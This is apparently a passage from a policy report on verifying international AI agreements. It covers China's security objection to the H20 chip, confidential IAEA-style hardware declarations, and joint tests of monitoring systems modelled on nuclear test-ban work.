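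The Chinese objection does well on the first test because it concerned a specific chip and particular functions, and a real American bill was behind it. It is harder to judge on the other tests. The regulator's request for proof of safety was reasonable, but proving that a complicated chip has no hidden function is very hard. Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. Like a chip inventory, a location check could expose smuggled chips. The security fear may be sincere even though China had commercial reasons to emphasise it.

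None of these governments was responding to a formal offer of treaty inspection with safeguards, so the most informative test of whether confidentiality is a pretext has not yet happened. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests one measure that such an offer could include. Companies would give a central authority a detailed list of the hardware in each data centre, and the authority would keep it confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' nuclear declarations. The paper rates this as hard to achieve for now because no such authority exists.

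Governments could also learn more before they negotiate by running the joint tests Daley recommends, which would measure both what a monitoring system can detect and what it leaks, including when someone combines its results with other data. There is a precedent in nuclear testing, where an international group of scientists spent about two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. A government that sincerely fears a power meter would expose its secrets has good reason to take part, since the results could prove it right, while one using secrecy as an excuse would risk having its claim disproved.
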